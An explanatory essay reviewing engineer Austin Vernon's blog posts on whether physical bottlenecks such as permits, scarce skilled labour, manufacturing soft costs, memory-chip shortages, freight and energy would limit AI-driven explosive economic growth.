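# Austin Vernon on the physical limits to AI-driven economic growth

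## Who Austin Vernon is and what he expects from AI

Austin Vernon is an engineer who has written a blog about energy, manufacturing, freight, defence and software since May 2021. He usually takes one industry at a time, works out what its products cost and why, and asks which new technology could change those costs. Since 2023 that technology has often been AI or AI-controlled robots. Economists and AI researchers dispute whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times faster, or whether the slowness of making, moving and approving physical things would hold it back. Vernon's essays bear on this question, but he has not given a general answer, so readers have to piece his view together from essays on single industries. He is optimistic about AI in the physical world, and he worries more about delays, shortages of skilled people and slow approvals than about running out of materials.

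In this dispute, explosive growth means world output growing about 30% a year, roughly ten times recent rates. *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, uses nearly the same threshold, about ten times the rates common in today's most advanced economies. The doubling time, which is how long output takes to double, is about 2.6 years at 30% a year (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3) and about 23 years at 3%. A bottleneck is the input or step that limits total output however much the others improve.

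Physical production matters to the dispute because AI can add to the supply of labour much faster than anyone can add machines and buildings. Cunningham (2026) works through a textbook case of 100 million AI systems in the United States, each equal to a human worker. The number of systems doubles every year, so the effective workforce roughly doubles too. In the standard growth model, output depends on labour to the power of two-thirds and capital to the power of one-third. Doubling labour alone then raises output by about 59%, since 2^(2/3) ≈ 1.59 (Cunningham gives a lower figure, a third). For output to double every year in Cunningham's case, capital has to grow as well. Capital grows in the model when people invest, but in practice somebody has to order the parts, get the permits and build the factory, and Vernon writes about how long this takes. The dispute is unresolved. Grilo (2026),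 in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, judged that the researcher Damon Binder had shown an industrial explosion, in which AI-run robots and factories build more robots and factories at an accelerating rate, to be possible, while saying very little about how likely it is.

### Background and interests

Vernon has a degree in chemical engineering and worked at a large processing plant. In 2022 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him for almost two and a half hours in *Austin Vernon*, and began by remarking that people knew little else about him. Vernon replied that he wanted his ideas known but cared less about being famous. He told Patel that the plant ran 99.7% of the time and that its staff earned their bonuses by keeping it running, so any proposal to change something terrified everyone. He left, later sold a data service for the oil and gas industry, and by 2022 was working in his garage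 on a way to make fuels and chemicals from carbon dioxide, water and electricity.

Vernon started his blog to teach himself cryptography. His first post on another subject, about why it is hard to build houses more cheaply, did well on Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers, and he kept writing. He has published more than seventy posts, on subjects including geothermal drilling, nuclear regulation, naval shipbuilding, drones and Rockefeller's Standard Oil.

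He also has work and money at stake in some of what he writes about. In *The Quick Summary* in August 2025, he described Standard Thermal, a start-up he had led for about two years. It stores solar energy as heat in large piles of dirt and aims to supply it year-round at a price competitive with American natural gas. At the time, it had three permanent employees, a 100-kilowatt test site in Oklahoma and a plan to build its first customer systems in 2026.

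Vernon's manufacturing investments warrant more caution from readers. In *Manufacturing and the US Economy* (February 2026), he praised young firms that quote and make custom parts quickly, and called such companies great investments. He disclosed in an appendix that he had "stumbled into investing" in several of them while writing. He marked Blitz Panel, RMFG, Digital Metal and Obie Industries with asterisks, and invited other start-ups to apply to him for money. SendCutSend, the sheet-metal company that supplies most of his figures, has no asterisk, nor does its rival Osh Cut. His investments don't make his numbers wrong, but he stands to gain if investors believe his prediction that firms of this kind will absorb the old machine shops.

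### Why software barely moved productivity

Vernon's expectations of AI grew out of an older puzzle. US productivity growth slowed after 1970, and computers did little to revive it, apart from a short burst in the late 1990s and early 2000s. In *Software's Impact on Productivity* (August 2021), Vernon attributes this to the way software spreads. Economists call electricity, steel and the steam engine general-purpose technologies. A few talented people turn something complicated into a product, which many other producers can then easily use in their own. What Vernon calls management technologies, such as the assembly line, are harder to adopt because each firm has to reorganise its own work, and most can't. The public benefits only as the few firms that succeed take customers from the rest. Vernon notes that the United States has had thousands of carmakers, but only a few were able to adopt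 the assembly line. He argues that software, apart from e-mail, messaging and the like, also spreads this way, even though it looks like electricity.

A programmer has to spell out every step of a process, including the ones a human worker would pick up by watching. Anyone asked to put peanut butter on bread knows to open the jar first, but a program has to include that step. Few processes are identical at that level of detail, so a program general enough to sell to every company fits none of them very well, and one tailored to a particular company is expensive to write.

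Companies also tend to put software in the wrong place. Vernon's example is the Pullman Company, which in 1916 built railway cars in a plant with 35 departments. Many of them depended on the brass works, where seven managers and 350 workers struggled with the plant's orders while people from other departments pestered them for parts. Pullman made every department order on elaborate forms, and 47 clerks took over the scheduling from the seven managers. The saving on each car repaid the extra wages many times over, because the brass works was the bottleneck. A new machine further down the line would not have raised the plant's output. Vernon thinks most business software is like that machine. Firms buy standard packages for accounting or personnel, where they already have spare capacity, and can then earn a return only through layoffs.

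In Vernon's account, the companies that do gain write software for their own core process and grow large enough to pay for it. This happens slowly, as with Amazon, which started in 1994 and still had less than 10% of retail sales in 2020. He concluded that software rearranges inputs, so large advances need "better inputs and more of them". He expected the next general-purpose technologies to come from energy, transport, biology or materials, which explains much of his later choice of subjects.

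He told Patel that the easy parts of a job get automated first and each later step takes more code to cover rarer cases, which is why software has brought no "runaway productivity growth". The problem is worse in physical systems. A programmer can separate two parts of a program that interfere with each other almost for free, but splitting an electricity grid into sections takes very expensive equipment, and someone still has to coordinate their operation. He also warned that when firms automate, they are tempted to improve one step too early. They would often do better to redesign a difficult part so that it is easy to make, and then they may not need the robot.

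The popular economics blog Marginal Revolution featured Vernon's essay in *Why software hasn’t done more to improve productivity* (2021), calling it "quite interesting". The essay is better at describing the mechanism than at measuring its effect. Vernon gives cases but doesn't estimate how much of the productivity slowdown they account for, and he doesn't explain the burst of productivity growth in the late 1990s. If software could lift productivity for several years then, a theory of slow diffusion should account for it.

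Vernon wrote that neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, were "stupid, literally". He said they failed on anything missing from their training data, needed huge quantities of labelled examples and had mostly niche uses. General language models, which learn mainly from unlabelled text, have since overturned that assessment. But he also pointed out that human brains are neural networks, so their potential is high. He proposed judging the networks by whether they improve faster than the remaining jobs grow in complexity, which still seems a good test.

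### Companies built around AI agents

By the end of 2024 Vernon was asking how a company should organise itself around AI that clearly worked. *Integrating AI Agents into Companies* (Vernon, 2024) argues that an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by itself, can do in minutes what takes a competent person a day if it has the context, but that it often doesn't. Employees know who really decides things, what a colleague's silence means and where the spare parts are. They learn this by asking one another, but an agent that has to wait for a person to answer loses its main advantage, which is speed.

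Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a task takes one day and then waits four days for approval. An agent that does the task in five minutes cuts the total from five days to about four, so the customer gets the result only about a fifth sooner. Nearly all of Vernon's recommendations aim to shorten this kind of wait.

Vernon begins with documentation. Most organisations never record how they operate, because asking a co-worker takes less effort than keeping a manual up to date. Agents make the manual the easier option, since they read quickly and can help maintain it. Vernon connects this to his 2021 argument by saying that writing a company wiki amounts to programming in ordinary language, which is more compact than code and open to more people. If he is right, AI loosens the constraint he had blamed for software's poor record.

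Next, Vernon would replace reviews with approval in advance. People like a review at the end because a full list of requirements takes a long time to write and is usually wrong. Agents can write requirements and tests for each speciality in a few minutes. Work that meets the agreed standard then continues without waiting, and the company releases it gradually and watches for an unusual number of errors. Vernon would keep the review for simpler tasks, where a person asks for something and looks over the result.

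To protect quality, Vernon borrows a rule from Toyota, where any worker may halt the production line on seeing a mistake. He thinks AI agents should have the same authority and use it when their uncertainty passes a set threshold, much as Waymo's driverless taxis stop and consult a human operator when they can't handle a situation. This is the weakest part of the scheme, because an agent that is confidently wrong doesn't stop, and each stop brings a person back into the process. The scheme therefore needs a team that can respond within seconds or minutes, and each stop must lead to a permanent fix so that the same problem doesn't recur.

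Vernon's remaining advice follows from the same concern with waiting. He says companies should design processes around what agents do well, have them explore many more designs before production starts, reduce the number of steps that need a human, and drop most low-level meetings. He expects the best companies to treat an agent's waiting time as Toyota treats inventory, as waste to eliminate. He also thinks new companies will find this easier than old ones because they can put their whole context into text from the start. That sounds a lot like the assembly line, with gains arriving as new firms displace old ones. Nothing in the essay suggests that agents would speed up this displacement as much as they speed up office work.

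### What stays slow

Machines that handle physical objects do not get the same speed-up. Vernon writes that a robot arm won't do a given task 100 times faster than a person. He expects the gain to come from organisation. Supervisors can put many robots on a job at once and save on training, coordination and switching between tasks, so the whole job might take far less time even if no single motion is faster. His example is a house built in one day. Agents will also need much better digital models of physical work before their advice on assembling a house is detailed enough to matter, and he expects these models to come from data from robots and human assembly workers. He was more definite in July 2025. In *AI's Impact on the Physical World*, he answered the complaint that AI changes only the digital world by arguing that robots in freight would have a dramatic effect on the economy.

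Delays outside the company are harder to remove. Vernon expects permits and similar roadblocks to become "even more costly to prosperity" as everything else speeds up. If a permit takes three months, a house still takes three months even if it can be built in a day. He adds that AI will help people fight these roadblocks, and that the freest and most open economies should benefit most.

He closes by calling this the dawn of an era "that will likely span decades". That doesn't commit him to forecasting slow growth, since growth could be fast throughout those decades. If world output grew at 30% a year, for example, it would be about 190 times as large after twenty years.

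Part of the essay's account of the models is now dated. Saying that agents could turn a day's work into minutes was generous in December 2024, but it is now an ordinary description of much software work. Vernon called the models' lack of context a weakness "at this moment" and expected significant improvement. Agents have since become much better at searching a company's files and code for what they need, so people need to prepare less material by hand. In February 2026, Vernon reported that AI-written software was letting small teams digitise trades such as machining and casting, which had previously required too much programming. His points about sign-offs, permits and robot arms are much less dated because they didn't depend on what a 2024 model could do.

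In these essays and the Patel interview, Vernon says nothing about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the mental work people do), a takeoff (a runaway acceleration of AI or of the economy), or how fast output might grow. No later interview on those subjects has turned up, though he may have discussed them in his posts on X.

The closest he comes is in an exchange with Patel about energy. Patel asked whether raw materials would become the bottleneck once energy was abundant. Vernon answered that the "ultimate limit" was human capital, meaning skilled people, and that cheap energy helps by freeing them from having to save it. He saw no hard limit on batteries once people had built the mines and factories, and he thought chips would constrain computing for a while before energy did. He was not talking about AI, but if skilled people are the ultimate limit, then AI that can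 do their work relaxes that limit. Someone who believes in explosive growth could therefore accept his premise.

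## Factories, machines, materials and freight

Vernon's February 2026 essay *Speed Can Reindustrialize America* applies his argument about scarce skilled people to manufacturing. He notes that the United States is already the world's second-largest manufacturing country, with a sector worth about $3 trillion. American factories do well with goods that are costly to ship, sell in large numbers or hardly change from year to year, such as cement, petrol and dishwashers. They do badly at low-volume manufacturing, or making parts or machines in small numbers.

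The reason is that before a run starts, someone has to program the machine, design a mould or work out the order of the steps. A factory that makes a million identical clips spreads this cost over a million clips, while a shop that makes ten brackets spreads it over ten. Manufacturers have long known about this problem. The National Research Council's *Limited Affordable Low-Volume Manufacturing* (2014) summarises a workshop where participants kept asking where low volume begins, and wanted the term to cover factories with variable demand or many different products.

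Capital goods, the machines and equipment that factories use to make other things, are mostly low-volume products themselves, so the same problem slows their supply. AI-driven growth would need more of them as well as extra labour.

### One small order

An engineer who needs ten steel brackets for a prototype e-mails a drawing to a local shop. Someone at the shop reads it, asks a few questions, prices the metal and writes a quote, which can take weeks. The engineer's company issues a purchase order. A programmer at the shop lays out the job for the cutting machine, the metal arrives, and the order waits behind other orders. The first bracket may come out wrong. If the brackets need a coating, they go to a second shop with its own queue. Then someone writes an invoice. The cutting and bending might take minutes, but the lead time, from ordering the brackets to receiving them, can be months.

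Soft costs come from all this quoting, programming, paperwork and coordination, as opposed to metal and fabrication. Vernon estimates that the extra labour adds hundreds or thousands of dollars to a small order, and that steel is only a few percent of the total. In an invented example, the ten brackets need $20 of steel, half an hour of an operator's time at $25 an hour, and eight hours of office work at $75 an hour. The order costs about $630, or $63 a bracket, and steel is 3% of the total. If an order for 10,000 brackets needs the same eight hours of office work, each bracket costs about $3.30.

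Vernon also argues that the salaries and other fixed costs a firm pays while waiting for a part far exceed the part's list price. That is surely true of a start-up whose only prototype is stuck without the part, but less so of a firm whose engineers have other work to do. He adds that Chinese suppliers can deliver faster than American ones because they put so many people on the job and can send valuable parts by air.

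Late parts hurt machine builders more than most buyers, because a machine can't ship until its last part arrives. If a machine needs 200 custom parts and each has an independent 99% chance of arriving on time, the chance that they all do is only 13%.

### How SendCutSend removes the office work

SendCutSend, based in Reno, Nevada, started selling custom sheet-metal parts in 2018. A customer uploads a design and sees at once whether the company can make it, what it will cost and when it should arrive. After payment, software turns the customer's file into machine instructions, schedules the job to waste little metal or labour, and generates the shipping label. Workers load the sheets, lift out the parts and handle them for a few seconds at each further step, such as bending or powder coating. Parts arrive in a few days. Vernon reports that the company has about 350 employees and more than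 $100 million in annual sales.

SendCutSend (2026) later announced a $110 million investment in May that valued the company at about $1 billion. Garfinkle (2026), in *‘I love taking VC dollars and turning it into jobs’*, reported another round in October at a $2.1 billion valuation. Vernon had written that loans were the company's only outside capital, but the company said it had earlier raised $6 million from friends and family. Patrick Collison, who co-led the May round, had also given Vernon feedback on the essay, so his investment isn't quite independent support for its thesis.

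SendCutSend plans to spend more than $250 million of its own and its investors' money on larger plants and more of them. Andrew Reed, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia, told Garfinkle that the company can "turn dollars into shorter lead times" and build closer to its customers. Software eliminated the office work for each order, and faster service now depends on buildings, machines and staff.

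Other shops can't buy the same software because SendCutSend's millions of lines of code are written for its own machines, customers and layout. Vernon thinks a general product would fail because slight variations ruin parts and each shop would wait too long for fixes. He made the same complaint about business software in 2021. Laser cutting was also an easy place to start, since a flat sheet needs only two dimensions. Machining, casting, welding and moulding take far more code, so AI-written software should help most there. Vernon says such software reduces the money a start-up needs up front and has already helped newer firms substantially, though he gives no figure.

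### Robot arms, construction and moulds

Vernon is much less enthusiastic about robot arms. An arm saves an hourly worker the time spent loading a machine, but he says the skilled labour to install, program and maintain it usually costs far more than the arm itself. The United States has plenty of hourly workers and too few skilled ones, so using skilled labour to save hourly labour is often a bad trade. China has many underemployed engineering graduates who will program robots for a fraction of the American wage, which helps explain why it installs so many more. In a low-volume shop, where the work keeps changing, an arm can easily lose money if it needs reprogramming more than a few times a year.

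Sacra's *standard bots*, a profile of an American robot maker, lists the company's robot arms at $29,500 to $49,500 and says a working installation typically costs more once the buyer adds tooling and integration. That fits Vernon's account. But at least some small shops are finding a way to use the arms. The robot maker's customers include independent machine shops, and Sacra estimates that the company's annualised revenue rose from about $4 million in 2024 to $24 million in 2025.

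AI that writes robot programs would relieve the programming shortage that makes robot arms a poor buy. Vernon accepts that this will make arms more productive, but he would still digitise the office work first. An arm needs correct information about each job, and people remain more flexible where the work varies. His reasoning still implies that cheap programming should bring many more arms into American factories.

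Vernon describes large projects such as chemical plants and chip factories as complex construction jobs that take huge amounts of labour and have no permanent learning curve. He cites drilling costs, which can differ two- or threefold between active oil and gas regions a few hundred miles apart, and can be five times as high where there is no steady activity. Geology probably explains part of this, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labour. AI can help with detailed design and construction management, both of which have many soft costs. Vernon names Unlimited Industries, a start-up that uses AI to complete the detailed design before construction begins, which should mean fewer overruns. Such projects still need welders, electricians and permits.

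Hard tooling, the moulds and dies for one particular part, also slows things down. A mould can take months to make, and Vernon says production runs must reach hundreds of thousands of parts to pay for it. The 3D-printer manufacturer Josef Prusa gives a lower figure in *Low-tech hi-tech and how to bring manufacturing back*, where he says a mould costs his company tens of thousands of dollars or euros and usually starts to make sense above 60,000 pieces. He also says he moulds a part only when he knows he won't improve it for a long time, which supports Vernon's more important claim that expensive tooling makes firms keep old designs.

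Making a mould takes months mostly because of the skilled work involved, especially design and testing. A machine can often cut the block of tool steel within hours. Software can take over much of the design and the machine programming. Firms can also avoid hard tooling by cutting and bending sheet metal instead of stamping it, or by 3D-printing moulds for casting, as one start-up Vernon has invested in does.

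### A gain that comes only once

Vernon says low-volume shops may use their machines only 10% to 20% of the time, because set-up is slow and planning is poor. He thinks full digitisation can raise that to nearly 100%. Going from 15% to 100% would let the same machines make about 6.7 times as much. An economy would take a little over seven years to grow that much at 30% a year, and about 64 years at 3%.

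But a machine can't run more than 24 hours a day, so this growth has a limit. If the change took 20 years to spread, output per machine in these shops would rise about 10% a year over that time, and then this source of growth would end. It also applies only to low-volume shops, because high-volume factories already have to keep their machines much busier to pay for them.

The calculation assumes that customers want 6.7 times as many parts, and that the shops can get 6.7 times as much metal and enough people to load it. If orders stay the same, 15% of the machines can do all the work, and the rest sit idle or are scrapped. Vernon expects many of the old shops to close, but he also expects the market to grow a lot, because he thinks the customer's total cost, including the wait, can fall tenfold or more. He doesn't estimate how many more parts people would buy at that price, though the increase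 in output depends on it.

Keeping machines very busy also creates long queues, which is a problem for a business that sells fast turnaround. In the simplest queueing model, where one machine serves orders that arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait equals the average job length times ρ/(1−ρ), where ρ is the share of time the machine is busy. With half-hour jobs, the wait is two hours at 80% use, nine and a half hours at 95% and about two days at 99%. A large firm can shorten the wait by sharing one queue among many machines, which is another reason to expect consolidation. A machine used 80% of the time still does more than five times as much work as one used 15% of the time.

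Growth can stay high only if something keeps improving, and Vernon's best candidate is the speed at which engineers can revise physical products. If each version of a machine is 5% better than the last, a new version every two years gives about 2.5% improvement a year, and one every six months gives about 10%. The higher rate lasts as long as engineers keep finding 5% improvements, which may get harder. He also expects cheap parts with short lead times to lower the price of capital goods, which would make factories more competitive and bring in more orders for parts. This loop resembles the start of an industrial explosion, but he doesn't give a growth rate for it.

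### Materials and the memory shortage

More output needs more material, but Vernon isn't very worried about supply. The United States makes most of its own steel, cement, timber, fertiliser and bulk chemicals. These industries suit the country because a few enormous plants serve many markets with relatively little labour. It produces less of the minor materials, such as rare earths, which need complicated processing and a lot of skilled work for a small market.

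The world market for rare earths is worth less than $5 billion a year, so Vernon would rather store them than divert engineers to producing them. He reckons a warehouse of about 20,000 square feet could hold several years' supply, which would give the country time to start production if imports stopped. Rare-earth magnets account for about 80% of the market's value, and clever motor designs can often use ordinary iron ferrite magnets instead. For aluminium, he favours plants that use computer vision to sort scrap, because they cost a fraction as much as a new smelter and are quicker to build.

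All of this applies to an economy growing at ordinary rates. If material use grew 30% a year along with output, it would be almost 14 times as high after a decade, and a stockpile meant to last five years would run out in a little over three. Recycling would also help less, because scrap comes from goods made years earlier, when the economy was smaller.

The AI build-out already faces a serious shortage on which these ideas can be tested, that of DRAM, the working memory of computers. Demand is so high that DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 while shipments rose only about 4%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, so customers were paying about 4.5 times as much per unit. Beren (2026), in *Micron’s 50% Problem*, quoted the head of the American memory maker Micron as saying that in many cases the company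 could meet only half to two-thirds of its key customers' demand.

The immediate cause is a shortage of factory space. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory, which S&P Global (2026) reported takes more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as conventional DRAM, so a manufacturer that switches production to AI memory makes fewer bits overall. A memory plant costs $15 billion to $20 billion and typically takes several years to start up, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. On its earnings call for the third fiscal quarter of 2026, Micron blamed slow plant construction, a shortage of skilled trade workers, complex regulations including permits, and the need for more energy infrastructure.

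That list includes skilled workers and permits but no raw materials, much as Vernon would expect, and it supports his claim that capital-intensive projects are also labour-intensive. His remedies fit this case less well. Instant quotes for small orders would hardly help, because memory is a standard product that factories already make in enormous numbers, and buyers can't build up a stockpile when manufacturers sell everything they make. Some buyers have partly compensated by using less memory. Swain (2026), in *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*, reported that cloud companies and server makers had moved some machines from 96- and 128-gigabyte modules to 32- and 64-gigabyte ones.

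Vernon's longer-term answer is for start-ups or a company like Tesla to rethink how chips are made. He criticises chipmakers for copying each plant exactly, because it leads them to avoid changes that would raise productivity. Even if he is right, a new process would take years to develop and would still need factories. Swain reported in October that Micron expected memory-chip supply to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and couldn't say when supply would catch up with demand. Herbst (2026) reports in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* that the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, thought supply and demand were unlikely to balance before late 2028.

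These executives have reasons to stress scarcity. Three firms make more than 90% of the world's DRAM, and CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* points out that suppliers and their shareholders benefit from the shortage. Expansion may also be slow partly because the industry has a history of gluts and suppliers are wary of building too much. Even so, a more than fourfold price increase brought very little extra supply within a year. That delay is a bigger problem for forecasts of explosive growth than limited quantities of steel or rare earths.

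### Why Vernon puts freight robots first

In his July 2025 essay on logistics, Vernon argues that robots that move goods would change the physical economy most. Logistics makes up about 10% of the US economy, and the last few miles of delivery are especially expensive. A van driver carrying 500 pounds of parcels costs about as much as a lorry driver carrying 30 tons of freight, or about 120 times as much per pound.

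His main example is a $9 phone case. It costs perhaps $0.50 to make, but he estimates that packing, shipping, Amazon's fees and spare inventory add about $6. In the system he imagines, small driverless vehicles carry single pallets between hubs, and drones move the goods between pallets and take them to the door. The costs for one case are:

| Step | Assumptions | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers at four hubs | One minute of drone time at each, at $2.50 an hour, plus $0.25 to move each pallet of 500 cases | $0.17 |
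| Road journey | 500 miles at $0.10 a mile, shared by 500 cases | $0.10 |
| Drone to the customer | 8 miles each way at $0.03 a mile | $0.48 |
| Total | | $0.75 |

Making and delivering the case would then cost $1.25 instead of $6.50, and the customer would have it within 13 hours of ordering. A robot arm in the factory might save a few cents. Even if the factory made the case at no cost, the total would fall by only 8%. Mass production has already removed most of the labour, so Vernon expects that production robots won't lower the cost floor, the lowest cost a manufacturer can reach. He thinks they will instead allow more variety, smaller production runs and faster development.

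The final drone flight accounts for almost two-thirds of the $0.75, and its price is a forecast. Manna, the cheapest operator Vernon cites, was charging $4 a delivery in 2025 and hoped to reach $1. At $4, logistics for the case would cost $4.27, and most of the saving would disappear. At $1, they would cost $1.27, which is still a large saving. Vernon says that for the system to work, one person would have to supervise thousands of drones, and loading and sorting would have to be automated.

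A phone case is also close to the ideal example because it is tiny, cheap and sold one at a time. Vernon expects freight robots to cut out middlemen in logistics, wholesale and retail activity worth about 20% of GDP, and to reorganise another 10% to 15%. If the robots freed every worker and machine in that 20% to do something equally productive elsewhere, output would rise by a quarter. That gain would be enormous by ordinary standards, but an economy growing 30% a year would add as much in about ten months, and the robots could free those resources only once.

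Vernon's ranking also depends on what people are buying. Delivery accounts for most of the cost of a phone case, but very little of the cost of a custom packaging machine or chip-making tool. The cost and production time of those machines come mainly from design, parts and assembly, so an economy trying to build many more of them would gain more from the production methods in his 2026 essay than from cheaper freight.

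## Houses, power supply and permits

Crews have to build houses, power plants and data centres on site, whereas factories can ship goods like brackets and phone cases anywhere. In *How to Build a House in One Day* (April 2023), Vernon describes how AI-controlled humanoid robots could speed up this work. He says builders already know how to work fast. In a competition in the early 1980s, workers put up an ordinary timber-framed house in under three hours, to the building code and with no prefabrication. But a team had spent months planning it, many of the workers stood around waiting to do a few minutes of work, and a normal builder can't hire fifty plumbers at once.

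### A hundred robots and one house

A house takes 1,500 to 5,000 man-hours to build, depending on its size and complexity. A hundred robots working nonstop at human pace would need 15 to 50 hours. Vernon says a hundred could build most houses in a day, which is true of houses that need up to 2,400 man-hours. Elsewhere in the essay he supposes a robot half as capable as a person, and a hundred of those would need 30 to 100 hours. Even 100 hours, about four days, would be a tiny fraction of the usual six to twelve months.

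Most of the saving comes from working when the site would otherwise be empty. If a 3,000-hour house takes nine months, the site gets about 11 man-hours of work a day, which is less than two people's shifts. The site is empty at night and at weekends, and may stay empty until the next contractor or inspector is free. Dozens of robots could work side by side almost round the clock, and each could switch from carpentry to plumbing without anyone booking a plumber. They would still do far more of the steps in order than the competition crew did, because cutting each piece after fitting the last one makes it possible to allow for warped timber and earlier mistakes.

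Materials would have to arrive just as fast. Vernon borrows a method from the oil fields, where suppliers leave trailers of generic parts on site, swap them out to restock them and charge for what the crew uses. He would keep one and a half houses' worth of supplies at hand, because a miscount or a broken part could stop the whole crew. Custom windows and plumbing fittings would still need planning. Cheap robot labour might also move some work, such as mixing concrete, from factories back to the site.

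Adding robots doesn't speed up building permits or customers' decisions, such as choosing a kitchen. Vernon would charge customers for the delays their changes cause. He points out that a city would have about 1/200 as many sites active at once, so it could place an inspector with every crew or have a small team watch video from the robots. He doesn't mention that concrete takes days to gain its strength, though the three-hour house shows that builders can work around this.

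The price of a new home would fall much less than the time it takes to build. Construction makes up about 60% of the cost and labour about half of that, so cutting wages by 80% would make the home about a quarter cheaper. Vernon thinks robot labour could cost a few dollars an hour if Tesla reaches its target of $20,000 for a humanoid robot.

Most robots that builders have bought so far do a single job, such as marking out floors, drilling ceilings or finishing plasterboard. They can speed up one trade, but building a house in one day requires robots that move between trades and solve problems on their own. Robots that skilled people had to program for each house would have the same drawback that Vernon sees in factory robot arms. He expected robot crews to start with human handlers, which might raise labour bills at first, and thought customers would pay extra for speed.

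In the house essay, Vernon writes that AI software alone might struggle to raise productivity quickly, because only so many jobs can be done entirely remotely. He estimates that the United States would need about 11 million new robots a year for its labour force to grow at double-digit rates, assuming each robot is half as capable as a person and works 16 hours a day. His arithmetic is right, since each robot would do about 2,900 human-equivalent hours a year, or 1.6 ordinary jobs, so 11 million would add the equivalent of nearly 18 million workers to a labour force of about 170 million. In the standard growth model, that would raise output by about 7% in a year if nothing else grew. Vernon expects robot production to keep compounding after that, but he notes that Ford, GM and Tesla took a decade or two to reach comparable volumes.

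### Solar panels without the grid

Vernon expects robot crews to help very large projects even more than houses, because interest can be half the upfront cost of a nuclear plant that takes over ten years to build. His own proposals for power supply avoid such projects. He summarised *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable* (April 2024) by saying that solar panels and batteries can be a compelling way to power data centres if engineers optimise the design. He made the wider case for off-grid solar in *Expanding the Universal Marginal Energy Source* (August 2025).

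The marginal source of energy is the one people turn to when they need more, and it largely determines how much work they can do and where. Oil has been the marginal source since the Second World War, but its supply has been tight since the 1970s. Vernon thinks solar power could replace it. Over 30 years, one panel that two people can carry produces as much electricity as ten tons of coal. A buyer can install one panel or millions, and the sun shines nearly everywhere. By contrast, Vernon calls the electricity grid a "premium service". Connecting to it adds several hundred dollars per kilowatt to the cost of a power plant and sometimes years to the schedule, and customers pay more than twice the wholesale price.

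Vernon describes the design in his companion essay on storage. Panels cost $200 to $250 per kilowatt in the United States, but a finished solar farm costs about $1,150. He would remove the motors that turn the panels to follow the sun and the grid connection, which alone costs more than $300 per kilowatt. Panels lying almost flat on lightweight racks each produce less electricity, but they are cheap to install and need a half to a third of the land. He estimates that such a farm would cost $300 to $350 per kilowatt and produce electricity for as little as $16 per megawatt-hour, compared with $38 for the best American solar farms. Under what he calls the most optimistic assumptions, the farm would cost $100 per kilowatt and the electricity about $5 per megawatt-hour.

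Batteries can carry this power through the night, but winter is harder. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025) examined a one-gigawatt AI data centre and found a seasonal shortfall that batteries alone could not fill economically. Vernon says a typical American site needs about 1,500 megawatt-hours of storage for each megawatt of steady output. At $100 per kilowatt-hour, batteries would cost $150 million per megawatt. Storing the same energy as heat in dirt, at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, would cost $150,000 per megawatt.

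Vernon's start-up, Standard Thermal, is developing this technology. Solar electricity runs heaters inside a mound of earth, which reaches 600 °C or more, and pipes carry the heat out over several months. The system suits factories that need heat. Turning the heat back into electricity recovers only 40% to 45% of the energy. At his solar price of $16 per megawatt-hour, each megawatt-hour recovered would therefore use $36 to $40 worth of solar power, excluding the cost of the mound and turbine. Vernon would save on turbines by converting old coal plants.

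*Thermal Energy Storage in Dirt for Repowering Decommissioned Coal Plants* (Wongel, Dowling and colleagues, 2025), which Vernon co-wrote, gives a storage cost that covers only the capacity to hold energy and counts heaters and pipes separately. Vernon's own figure of less than $0.10 includes that equipment, but it was still partly a target in August 2025. He wanted heaters at $10 per kilowatt when packaged systems could cost hundreds, and ten months of tests had left him with large piles of dead heaters.

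Vernon favors solar because developers can copy one design many times and factories keep getting better at making panels. In an older essay, he reports that panel prices fall about 20% each time the total number made doubles. He adds that panels are only about a third of a solar farm's cost, so each doubling makes the farm about 7% cheaper. He therefore spends so much effort on the racks, wiring and paperwork.

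### Why he doesn't count on nuclear power

Many advocates of nuclear power blame its cost on regulation. The Abundance Institute's *The New Atomic Age* (2025) says the industry's struggles "aren't inherent to the technology", and cites Connecticut Yankee, a plant that took about five years and $1 billion in today's money to build. Vernon blames both the rules and the reactors, but doesn't give a percentage for either. In *A Nuclear Fission Regulatory Blank Slate* (October 2025), he says a nuclear plant employs 20 times as many people as a gas plant of the same size, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is only part of the reason.

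A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so operators have to be able to cool it in any disaster. Neutrons corrode metals and make some of them dangerously radioactive. Engineers building a gas turbine or solar inverter can put most of the safety functions into one standard piece of software, but too many parts of a reactor affect one another for that to work. Somebody has to check all the combinations, and whoever signs off on a mistake could lose their career over it.

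Vernon still thinks better rules would help, and he describes two possible systems. In one, the plant operators own a private regulator that can punish poor performers. They would have good reason to be strict, since an accident at one plant hurts them all. The other comes from Jack Devanney, founder of the nuclear start-up Thorcon. Operators would carry private insurance, keep the public two to five kilometres from large plants and pay fixed sums for harmful exposure. Regulators would judge plants by test results and assume that low doses of radiation do much less harm than current models suggest. Vernon says he isn't qualified to endorse that assumption.

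The United States is now trying a version of regulatory reform. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*, an executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, with proposed rules due within nine months. By July 2026 the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) had counted more than 25 new rulemakings. If rules are the main problem, new reactors should eventually become far cheaper, but on Vernon's account the improvement should be smaller. Vernon also argues in his 2026 manufacturing essay that comparisons with America's past ignore how much more its best workers now earn. That argument would also weaken the Connecticut Yankee example, though he wasn't responding to it.

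### How data centres get their power in 2026

Developers have adopted the off-grid part of Vernon's idea much faster than the solar part. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres, describes an OpenAI campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment and no grid supply. More than 500 gas engines of 4.25 megawatts each will power the campus, which was about to begin operating when the firm wrote. Anthropic's main Texas campus will have over 1.5 gigawatts of off-grid generation, and both Anthropic and Meta have signed deals for 300 to 500 megawatts of small gas generators.

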